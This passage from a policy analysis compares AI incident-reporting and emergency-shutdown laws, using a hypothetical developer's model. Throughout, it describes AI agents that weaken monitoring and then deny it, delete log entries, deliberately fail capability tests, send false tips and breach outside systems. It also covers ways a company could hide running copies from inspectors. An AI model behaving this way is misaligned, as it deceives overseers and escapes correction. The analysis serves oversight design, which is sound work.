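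| Event | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 53 | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software fault loses some of Heron's log entries | No | No | No |
| An agent weakens monitoring because it misreads an instruction | Arguable: it subverted monitoring, but to finish the task it had | No, because it deceived nobody | Probably |
| The agent then denies having done so | Unclear, because it misled a person and not a "mechanism" | Only if the lie helped it subvert controls and catastrophic risk rose | Yes, if it lied to an operator |
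| Heron 2 deliberately fails a hacking test | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |
| An agent sends the police a false tip | No | No | Probably not |

Ordinary error therefore triggers none of these clauses, while task persistence is a borderline case under the Kill Switch Act. The clauses also don't cover lies to outsiders, shown in the last row, because each applies only to deceiving the people or systems that monitor the model. A drafter could close part of this gap by covering specific conduct, such as an agent that files a false report with a public body or impersonates a real person without its operator's instruction. Covering every false statement to an outsider would go too far, because models constantly make factual mistakes.

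None of the clauses covers hiding by the developer or a user. The Kill Switch Act also lists interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, and because this isn't limited to interference by the technology, it could apply to a manager or customer who obstructs a shutdown. Otherwise, the main protection against a dishonest developer is a ban on false statements. SB 53 forbids a developer to make any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith. The general ban in the US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act covers only statements that a developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading, and only in the report it publishes when it releases a model. Larkfield publishes no such report while Heron 2 stays inside the company. The bill separately penalises companies that give false information in their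 registration, and the largest developers if they misrepresent facts when replying to outside assessors, but Larkfield could mislead the public about Heron 2 without breaking either rule.

### Proving an intention

ABC News reports that OpenAI said its agents' behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI had the model, the logs and the staff who built the model. A regulator with less access would find it very hard to prove that a model had an "intention", let alone that it had concealed one.

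Many models work through a problem in text before acting, and that text may provide evidence of concealment. If Heron 2 writes that it should delete an entry so that nobody notices, an investigator has strong evidence that it intended to hide something. But the absence of such a sentence proves little, and the agent that falsely denied weakening the monitoring shows that a model's account of its own actions can be wrong.

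Repeating the task gives better evidence. Suppose Larkfield runs it 200 times and sets up half of the runs so that a complete log would show a broken rule. If Heron 2 omits log entries in 2 runs from each group of 100, the cause is probably an ordinary fault. If it omits them in 2 of the harmless runs and 40 of the incriminating ones, the omissions clearly depend on what the log would show. Larkfield couldn't tell from this experiment whether Heron 2 "wants" to hide anything or has merely picked up a habit that training rewarded, but the danger to people relying on the log is much the same either way.

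Such an experiment takes days or weeks and requires a saved copy of the model and its tools, so a report should not have to wait for it. A better trigger would be something an engineer can observe: a model alters or deletes a record of its actions, disables a monitor, or gives a false answer about having done either. The developer would report this first and then investigate the cause. The AI Incident Reporting Act is close to this approach because it refers to "behavior", but the word "attempting" still makes the trigger depend on the model's purpose.

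This trigger would catch some innocent mistakes. The law could require developers only to log a fault if they repair it within a day and it hid no other incident. Dropping the word "intention" would make little difference, since an intention that never affects what a model does or says is nearly impossible to prove. Researchers could prove one if they had a reliable way to read a plan from a model's internal calculations, and an agency could add that method to the list once it existed.

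### When the clock starts

Reporting deadlines range from 48 hours to 15 days, but the event that starts the period can matter more than the period's length. Suppose Heron 2 alters a log on 1 March. A monitoring tool flags this on 11 March, an engineer confirms it on 14 March, and Larkfield's lawyers decide on 10 April that it was a triggering incident. The table assumes that the event qualifies under every text.

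| Text | Status | The clock starts when the developer | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | "becomes aware" of the incident | 15 days | 29 March or 25 April |
| SB 53 | Law, in force | discovers the incident | 15 days | 29 March or 25 April |
| SB 53 with California's proposed deadline | Recommendation | discovers the incident, if that wording stays | 48 hours | 16 March or 12 April |
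| FRONTIER Act | House bill | learns facts that support "a reasonable belief" | 72 hours | 17 March |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill | "knows, or reasonably believes" that it happened | 7 days | 21 March |

The first three rows have two dates because Larkfield could argue that it knew about an altered log on 14 March but discovered a triggering incident only when its lawyers identified it as one. A regulator would dispute this, and should win if the engineer's findings were clear. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the argument because the facts trigger its deadline, whatever the company concludes from them. Its 72-hour deadline could therefore pass almost four weeks before California's 48-hour deadline.

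CalMatters reports that the governor's advisers want to shorten California's 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours. The legislature should also change when the deadline starts running. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 already requires the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The FRONTIER Act would do the same.

A short deadline means some first reports will be wrong. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act let developers amend them, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to supplement them as facts emerge. This makes 72 hours reasonable for a first notice that contains little more than the date, the model and the suspected event.

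A reporting deadline also matters less if few kinds of incident have to be reported. In September Newsom asked state agencies how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to SB 53's narrow list, according to a CalMatters story republished by KPBS. The FRONTIER Act already lists loss of control as a reportable incident, even if it causes no harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, interprets this to mean that any model that breaks out of its test environment has evaded its developer's control, so the developer would have to report it within 72 hours. That is a natural reading, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a developer could argue that it kept control because it could still switch the model off.

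### Two delays of about two months

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The gap was at least 63 days (30 June to 1 September). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reports that the Philadelphia police also called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the false tip "unacceptable".

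A deadline would have shortened the Australian delay only if OpenAI knew about the breach well before September. If it knew in June, a 15-day limit would have required a report by mid-July, but if it found out in September, even a 48-hour limit would have made no difference. The slowest step is often the company's own detection, as when OpenAI took 12 days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach.

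The report would also have gone to the wrong government, because all four texts direct incident reports to American state or federal bodies. None requires a developer to tell the owner of the system its model entered. A drafter should add a duty to notify the owner by the same deadline, and allow a delay only if the police ask for one. With that notice, Australia could have checked the portal itself.

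Victims can't replace the developer's own monitoring. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the Philadelphia site marked the false tip as spam, and no one there had reason to suspect an AI company. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both create a channel for the public to report incidents. Officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. They should at least have to check public reports against the incidents developers have logged.

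### The incentive to look less

The Kill Switch Act doesn't require a company to monitor its models. Suppose Larkfield and its competitor Brightwater are both covered, and each has 40 triggering incidents in a year. Larkfield's monitoring catches three-quarters of them, so it files 30 reports. Brightwater checks a small sample of its agents' work, catches 5% and files two. Larkfield looks 15 times as dangerous from its reports, and it gives the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 occasions to consider an emergency order. Brightwater breaks no reporting rule because it was unaware of the other 38 incidents.

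Yona, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, asks how anyone will know if AI systems become very good at concealing their capabilities. The bill addresses this only through the department's power to investigate, and the department would need some reason to start an investigation.

Companies have their own reasons to monitor, because an agent that breaks into other people's systems can bring lawsuits and lose customers. The bill also requires the department to consider good faith and voluntary disclosure when it sets a penalty. These incentives are weaker where incidents harm outsiders and never become public, so companies are most likely to cut spending on monitoring there. A "reasonable belief" standard doesn't solve this problem either, because a company won't form a belief about an incident if it hasn't collected the facts.

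The law should therefore require both monitoring and tests of how well it works. An outside evaluator could stage harmless incidents without warning the monitoring staff. If Larkfield's staff find 15 of 20, their detection rate is about 75%, and its 30 reports suggest about 40 real incidents (30 ÷ 0.75). If Brightwater's staff find one of 20, their rate is about 5%, and its two reports also suggest about 40 (2 ÷ 0.05).

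These estimates are rough because they rest on only 20 staged incidents. A score of one out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so Brightwater might have had eight incidents or more than a thousand. Real concealment is probably harder to spot than a staged version, which would make the estimates too low. A poor score is still a good reason to order better monitoring, even if it can't give a reliable count of incidents.

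Protecting companies that report would further weaken the incentive. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Incident Reporting Act, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use its contents to regulate or penalise that developer. Governments could still act to prevent a danger, enforce the reporting duty, and sue on evidence they obtained independently. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reports. The bill would allow such a suit, but the state could not use the company's reports as evidence.

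This protection is a fair exchange for prompt and complete reports, but it is too generous to a company that reports late, after a journalist has called. The ban on using reports to regulate the developer is also too broad, because a regulator that learns of a faulty monitor should be able to order its repair even when no disaster is imminent. A drafter could limit the protection to penalties and lawsuits, and withdraw it from companies that report late or knowingly submit incomplete reports.

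### Duties that don't depend on detection

Some duties apply whether or not anyone suspects an incident. The table rates how well each would expose the three kinds of concealment.

| Duty | Hiding by the model | Hiding by the developer | Hiding by a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Good, if the model can't change them | Poor, unless an outsider can detect changes | Good for hosted models; none for a user's own copy |
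| Outside audits and access | Good, if auditors test the monitoring | Good, if they choose what to see | Limited to checking how the developer screens accounts |
| Register of large training runs | None | Good for a hidden model; poor for a hidden ability | None, unless the user trains a very large model |
| Whistleblower protection | Only if staff noticed something | Good | Poor, because the user's staff are rarely covered |

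The US House of Representatives text of the Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve its "telemetry", the automatic record of a system's activity, only after the company receives an emergency order. By then the relevant entries may be gone, or may never have been recorded. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest.

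Storing records is cheap enough for a general rule. If Heron's agents carry out a million tasks a day, with 200 steps per task and 10 kilobytes of records per step, they produce 2 terabytes of records a day, or 360 terabytes over six months. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, Larkfield would pay about $7,200 a month to store that much.

The software that runs the agents should write the log to a separate system where no agent can alter it. To guard against changes by Larkfield, the law could make the company send the regulator a daily fingerprint of the log, a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone edits any entry. The regulator could later use the fingerprints to check that the log was intact, without having held any of its contents. A fingerprint can't reveal entries that Larkfield left out from the start, which is a reason to combine logs with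 audits.

**Outside audits and access.** In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that two outside researchers with three weeks of deep access had found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents. These gaps would have been very hard to find from OpenAI's published documents, so an audit duty should include access to working systems.

The FRONTIER Act would give auditors of large developers timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A developer could not make an auditor's fee depend on the result. For the largest developers, a licensed assessor would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time so that the company could not soften a finding before officials saw it. Assessors would also have to list any material limits on their access. If Larkfield refused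 to show them its hacking tests, they would have to report the refusal.

**Registers of training runs.** The FRONTIER Act's register would list large developers and their owners, addresses and contacts, but not their models or training runs. Larkfield could therefore be properly registered while hiding Heron 2. According to CalMatters, California's advisers would have developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which would reveal one important internal use.

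A register of training runs above 10²⁶ operations would be fairly easy to check. On the illustrative chip from earlier, such a run takes 69 million chip-hours, or about 58 days on 50,000 chips. At one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, it would draw 50 megawatts. A cloud provider or electricity company would notice a customer that large, and officials could check the register against those companies' records, although heavy use might come from inference rather than training. Finch, the distilled model, would not appear on the register because its training needed only 2.5 million chip-hours, or about seven weeks on 2,000 chips.

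**Whistleblowers.** If Larkfield's managers hide a test result, the person most likely to reveal it is someone who worked on the test. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable colleagues about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

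These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices missing logs may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still help. CalMatters reports that the state's advisers would extend the protections to contractors and former employees. The protections should also cover all staff, because people outside the safety team may be the most likely to notice concealment.

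The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it compared, with New York's RAISE Act among the exceptions. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 among the state laws that the July bill's limits on state regulation target. California's whistleblower rules might survive, because they protect disclosures by employees and the bill's limits concern disclosures by developers. Congress should state expressly that those rules survive or add its own protections.

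### Privacy, trade secrets and false alarms

Logs of an agent's work contain other people's information. Drover's logs would include the broker's bank details and its carriers' emails, and a hospital's would include patients' notes. If a law made developers keep all of this for years, the logs would become an attractive target for thieves. The law could instead set different rules for the record of what an agent did and the content it handled. Larkfield might keep times, accounts, tools and destinations for a year, but delete the content after 30 days unless an alert or investigation required keeping it. Any employee or auditor who opened the content would have to record a reason. Some slow-moving incidents would become harder to reconstruct, but investigators would still know which systems the agent had contacted.

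Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because an auditor can inspect something without publishing it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* still reports industry complaints about "aggressive" auditing and data-sharing in an earlier draft of the federal bill. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers can require auditors to work on the premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. They can also remove sensitive passages from published reports if they justify each removal and send the government the full version. SB 53 requires developers to keep the full version for five years but doesn't require them to send it to anyone.

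The federal approach is better against a dishonest developer, who could easily hide a bad result by removing it if nobody checked the removals. Its limits on note-taking are riskier, because an auditor who can't take notes may be unable to support a finding that the company disputes. The law should therefore guarantee auditors a secure copy of the evidence behind each finding.

False alarms are the most serious practical problem. Suppose ten of Heron's million daily tasks involve concealment, and a good monitor catches eight of them but also flags one in every thousand innocent tasks. That produces about 1,000 false alerts a day, so fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, Larkfield needs 21 people working eight-hour days, and a regulator that received every alert would soon stop reading them.

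The duty to report should therefore begin once a person examines an alert and finds facts that support a reasonable belief. A deadline for that first check, perhaps 48 hours, would prevent Larkfield from leaving awkward alerts in a queue. Every three months, the company would report how many alerts it had and how many it dismissed, and an auditor would recheck a random sample of the dismissed alerts. If the sample contained real incidents, Larkfield would have to review the remaining dismissals from that period and report whatever it had missed.

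## Ordering a shutdown and checking that it happened

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force a company to withdraw its two newest models. No statute gave the government an emergency power over AI. The episode is good evidence of how fast a developer can obey such an order, and of how little procedure an order can involve when the law doesn't prescribe any.

### The June 2026 directive

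Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own staff, from both models unless the department granted a licence. The ban applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

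Anthropic cut off every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable's safeguards and prompted it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day of the cutoff, called the flaws minor. The company later found that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including one from China's Moonshot AI. Withdrawing Fable therefore did little to keep this ability from foreigners.

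Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the government's decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on "a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reports. But Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence and had to work out for itself which report had caused the order.

The department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos again after finding appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security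 risks proactively, DW reports.

The episode shows that a developer can quickly withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people, including those who reach it through other companies' clouds. But it didn't test whether a developer can shut a model down, because the letter still allowed Anthropic's American staff to run both models, and neither model was trying to avoid being stopped.

The order's legal basis was new. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence services. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the bureau had advised three times since 2009 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The law firm also found no precedent for using the military rule against every foreigner. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expresses doubt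 that letting a foreigner use Fable amounts to the "release" of technology that export law requires. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated. The department lifted the controls a week later.

Export law was also badly suited to the problem. Any user could have tried Amazon's technique, but the order distinguished users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable. The eventual fix was a filter on one kind of request, similar to the milder measures in the AI Kill Switch Act. An order to restrict Fable's security functions until the filter was ready might have spared most customers the disruption.

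### Grounds for an emergency order

The table compares four powers that lawmakers have written or proposed for AI. The FRONTIER Act's time limits come from a summary by PolicyRisk.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California recommendations | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | House bill | House bill | Not binding | Law, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 |
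| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of Commerce | State officials | European Commission |
| Required finding | A covered incident "has occurred" | Imminent catastrophic risk | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| What the order can do | Require proportionate action, up to a shutdown | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Shut the model down at once | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
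| Duration | No end date | About 45 days if provisional; up to 90 if final, and renewable | For the legislature to set | No fixed end date |
| Challenge | Petition to the Secretary, then an appeals court | Fast-tracked court cases | For the legislature to set | EU courts |

The Kill Switch Act lets the government act only after something has gone wrong. Suppose officials learn on Monday that a criminal group will use Heron to attack a power grid on Friday. Unless Heron has already done something on the bill's list, the Secretary of Homeland Security can't order Larkfield to stop it. The Secretary could identify the group's account as a risk, but without an emergency order, the bill only requires Larkfield to be able to suspend the account, not to actually suspend it.

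The FRONTIER Act has the opposite gap. The Secretary of Commerce could act before Friday, because the danger is catastrophic and imminent. But if Heron disabled a monitor when no disaster was expected, the Secretary would probably have no power to intervene, while Homeland Security would have that power under the other bill. A drafter could combine the two by letting officials issue an order after a listed incident, for as long as the danger lasts, or before any incident if they have credible evidence of serious harm to come. The threshold of harm could be lower for throttling one account than for stopping a whole model.

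Neither bill would have supported the June directive. The Kill Switch Act's list does not include a user getting round a model's safeguards, and finding minor software flaws is not an imminent catastrophe. However, the Act leaves export law as it is, so an official who couldn't meet the Act's test could still send another letter under export law. Congress could prevent this by making the emergency power the only way to force a developer to withdraw a hosted model from its customers, and keeping export controls for transfers of the weights.

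Homeland Security could also send an order only to "the covered entity at issue". If Larkfield licensed Heron to a cloud company that didn't itself meet the coverage test, the department could order Larkfield to stop its own copies but could not order the cloud company to do anything. Orders under the FRONTIER Act can extend further, to derivative models and to people who act together with the developer.

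In California, officials would step in only after a company had refused to contain its system. This gives the company, which knows its own servers best, the first chance to act, but it could waste hours if the company keeps promising a decision. The statute should say how long a delay counts as refusal, perhaps one hour during a continuing attack. The state would also gain the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such a cap would restrict Larkfield's research even if Heron had never misbehaved.

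The European Commission's power has the loosest legal test but probably the slowest procedure. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting a measure, and the company may offer commitments instead. This procedure suits a model with a persistent flaw, but not an agent that is moving through a hospital's network.

### Appeals and end dates

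Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and failure to reply would count as a refusal. On this timetable, Anthropic would have had an answer by 19 June, 11 days before the controls ended, but it might have learned little from it. The Secretary would have to explain the decision in a report to Congress, but the bill sets no date for the report and doesn't require the Secretary to give the company reasons.

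The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. It would have to file within 60 days of the order, but that deadline doesn't limit how long the court can take to decide.

The lack of an end date is a more serious flaw. An order depends on a finding that an incident "has occurred", which stays true forever. If Heron hid an action from a monitor in March and Larkfield repaired the fault in April, the order could still be in force in October unless a court found it no longer proportionate. The FRONTIER Act's time limits are better, but if a 90-day order followed a 45-day one, Heron could be shut down for 135 days before anyone had to justify a renewal. Developers now replace their models every few months, so that could be most of Heron's commercial life.

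Only the company can appeal under the Kill Switch Act. A customer such as Legion LegalTech would need other grounds to sue, and a hospital that relied on Heron would prefer an exemption to a lawsuit. The letter of 26 June is a useful precedent for an exemption because it restored named organisations' access to Mythos while the general ban continued.

A better rule would let an order take effect at once but require the Secretary to give the company written reasons within a day. The order would end after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The judge would ask whether the danger continued and whether a milder measure would be enough, and could examine secret evidence in private. Some repairs take longer than 14 days, as Anthropic's did, so extensions would be common, but the government would have to defend each one.

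### Checking that the model has stopped

When a company confirms that it has obeyed an order, the US House of Representatives text of the Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to verify this through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". The bill sets no deadline for the check, and only the company's confirmation triggers it. If the company confirmed nothing, the department would have to decide to open an investigation.

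Suppose the department orders Larkfield to stop all inference on Heron at noon. Each method can establish something different.

| Method | What it can establish | How it could mislead an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Larkfield no longer answers customers' requests | Larkfield's own software produces the data, and may leave out internal use |
| Audit | Larkfield's list of machines matches its chip purchases, cloud invoices and electricity bills | The records show that a machine exists, but not what it is running |
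| On-site inspection | A particular machine does not have Heron loaded | Inspectors can visit only some of the machines |

Officials could test the first point themselves by sending requests from ordinary accounts. They would learn much less from measuring the power that Larkfield's chips draw, because Larkfield would probably use the idle chips to run its other models. They would have to find out which weights each machine had loaded.

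Inspecting a small sample of machines isn't enough. Suppose Larkfield has 10,000 servers and 20 of them still run Heron. An inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 46% chance of finding any of the 20. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to check about 1,400. It would be more practical to run the department's own software on every server, then visit a random sample to check that the software is reporting correctly. The software should compare the weights as well as file names and fingerprints, because Larkfield could rename Heron or change its fingerprint by altering a few weights.

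The department should also check again after a week or two, when forgotten jobs have had time to restart. In July, OpenAI staff reported that work on the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach had stopped, but six days later they found another version running.

Even a perfect inspection of Larkfield's servers could not rule out copies elsewhere. Copying a file does not change the original, so Heron's weights would look the same whether or not an employee had taken a copy home. Network logs might show a large transfer, but only if Larkfield had kept the logs and the copy had left through the network. An inspector could ask for a list of everyone who had lawfully received the weights and then contact them, but nobody could list everyone who holds a stolen or published model.

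The confirmation should therefore be precise about what it covers. Larkfield could certify that every copy it runs on its own or rented computers, and every copy it licenses to others, had stopped by a stated time. It would also name everyone else who had received the weights and report any sign of theft. Officials should be equally careful in public. If they announced that Heron was "off" while copies were running abroad, hospitals and power companies might relax their precautions too soon.

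### What defying an order would cost

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the Act to apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day, while one with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day. The table shows the maximum fines relative to each company's revenue.

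| Maximum fine | Company earning $500 million a year | Company earning $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act, defying an order: $20 million a day | 15 days' revenue for each day | 15% of one day's revenue for each day |
| Kill Switch Act, other violations: $2 million a day | 1.5 days' revenue for each day | 1.5% of one day's revenue for each day |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an order: $10 million per violation per day | 7 days' revenue for each day | 7% of one day's revenue for each day |
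| FRONTIER Act, other violations: $1 million per violation per day | 0.7 days' revenue for each day | 0.7% of one day's revenue for each day |
| EU AI Act: 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 11 days' revenue in total | 11 days' revenue in total |

Relative to revenue, the fines in the two American bills would be 100 times as large for the smaller company as for the larger one. The larger company might make more money by defying a shutdown order than by obeying it. Suppose the model that the government wants stopped brings in about $68 million a day, half the company's revenue. If more than about 29% of that money is left after running costs, the company earns more each day by keeping the model on than it could lose in fines.

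Defying an order could lead to more than fines. The Attorney General could ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that ignored the court would risk being held in contempt. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order could face up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk. The threat of prison would worry executives however much their company earned. It could also make them obey a bad order without challenging it, which is another reason to provide a quick appeal.

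The EU's percentage treats companies of different sizes more equally. For the company earning $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, and the Kill Switch Act's fines would take 75 days to reach that amount. But the EU's maximum doesn't rise with each day a company disobeys, so a company that expected to pay it anyway would have less reason to stop. A drafter could combine the two approaches by setting the daily maximum at $20 million or one day's average revenue, whichever is higher.

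The Kill Switch Act's 30-day period for correcting technical defects also applies to emergency orders, which could weaken these penalties further. If Larkfield's stop command failed after an order and the repair took 30 days, the company could avoid up to $600 million in fines for the period when the public was most at risk. The bill should exclude emergency orders from the correction period. The Secretary could still reduce the fine for an honest failure, because the bill already counts good faith and culpability in setting the amount.

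### Objections to shutdown powers

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that proposals for kill switches leave "dangerously unclear" who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The complaint about what an order shuts off is fair, since the Kill Switch Act doesn't define "shut down". The bill is clearer about who decides, naming the Secretary to issue the order and two officials to consult, whose advice isn't binding.

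Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about abuse. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a mandatory kill switch over an information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability" and raises First Amendment concerns. According to the article, Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010, and the effort failed partly because of fears for free speech.

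Supporters can reply that officials would have no direct access to a company's servers, as Anadolu Agency points out. The company would have to carry out the order, the measure would have to be proportionate, and a court could review it. These limits matter, but they might not work fast enough. The bill's definition of loss of control has no minimum level of harm, so an administration that disliked Heron's answers about an election could look for a minor lapse and order a broad shutdown. A court might reverse the order only after the vote. The bill should allow orders that affect all users only when there is a serious danger, and forbid orders based on the political content of a model's answers.

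Officials could also fail to use the power when they should. WLRN reports that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed as a "hoax" the claim that AI will take over. Under both House bills the Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to, so an administration that shared this view could leave the power unused. Congress could at least require the Secretary to explain in writing, within a day or two of a very serious incident, why no order was necessary.

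Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the power in time to stop a cyberattack. The Hugging Face breach supports this, because the attack had been over for a week before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. An order would be more useful for keeping a dangerous model off while its developer finds the fault. Without one, a company losing money every day might restart the model too early.

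He also predicts that companies would do no more than the government requires, creating "a false baseline of safety". This could well happen if Larkfield only had to have a stop command and nobody tested it. Periodic outside tests, as California's advisers recommend, would make the baseline more reliable, and companies could still compete to exceed it. The magazine itself compares the bill to American rules on commercial drones, which it blames for letting China dominate the market. The comparison is weak because drone operators need approval before they fly, whereas the Kill Switch Act doesn't require approval before a company releases a model.

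The disruption a shutdown causes is a stronger objection. The June directive took Mythos away from organisations that were using it for cyber defence, and Axios reports that the directive also hampered American allies. An order issued during an attack could take a model away from the people using it to defend themselves. Larkfield could reduce the damage with the fallbacks and milder measures described earlier, but these would not replace the best model for defence. Before an order takes effect, the Secretary should therefore have to consider exempting vetted defenders, unless the model itself is attacking them.

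### California's lawsuit and the limits of an order

Governments can also act against a company under general law. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reports. A suit like this doesn't depend on any AI law's coverage test, list of incidents or exemption for testing, so it could succeed where the Kill Switch Act might not apply. A court can also make a company hand over internal documents and sometimes order it to change its practices.

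Lawsuits can take years, and their outcome is uncertain because the state would usually have to show that the company was at fault. If Bonta's suit covers the Hugging Face breach, the state could point to the warning on 27 June, when staff advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI could reply that nobody could have foreseen an attack on an uninvolved company from an apparently isolated test. A ruling against OpenAI would influence every developer, including small ones that the federal bills leave out. But it would come long after the agents had done their damage, so lawsuits can supplement emergency orders but can't replace them.

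The federal FRONTIER Act could limit California's proposed shutdown power. If it passed with its bar on new state duties for developers, and California then ordered Larkfield to shut down a model, the company would surely argue that Congress meant only the Secretary of Commerce to have such a power. Even if that argument failed, the state would have lost the reports and audits that could help it decide when to act. States would keep a smaller role, since their attorneys general could opt in to enforcing the federal act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Congress should say expressly whether a state may stop a model when federal officials decline to.

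The federal government has also used funding to discourage state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to federal efforts to override their laws.

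A company could also argue that California has no right to shut down a service nationwide. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian law on pork sales that affected farmers in other states, so an effect outside California doesn't by itself make a law invalid. But stopping every copy of Heron on servers in Texas would go much further than setting conditions for sales in California. The legislature could reduce the risk by letting officials first order Larkfield to stop serving Californians, and reserving a complete shutdown for dangers that order couldn't contain.

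Orders have uneven effects abroad. The June directive cut off customers in Europe who had no say in it, because Anthropic is an American company and controls the service from the United States. The European Commission can remove a model from the EU market but can't stop an American company from running it in America.

Checking compliance abroad would be harder still. If Larkfield kept servers in Dublin, American inspectors might need Larkfield's consent or help from the Irish authorities to examine them. The two governments could agree in advance that when one issued an order, the other would inspect the servers on its own territory and share the results within a day.
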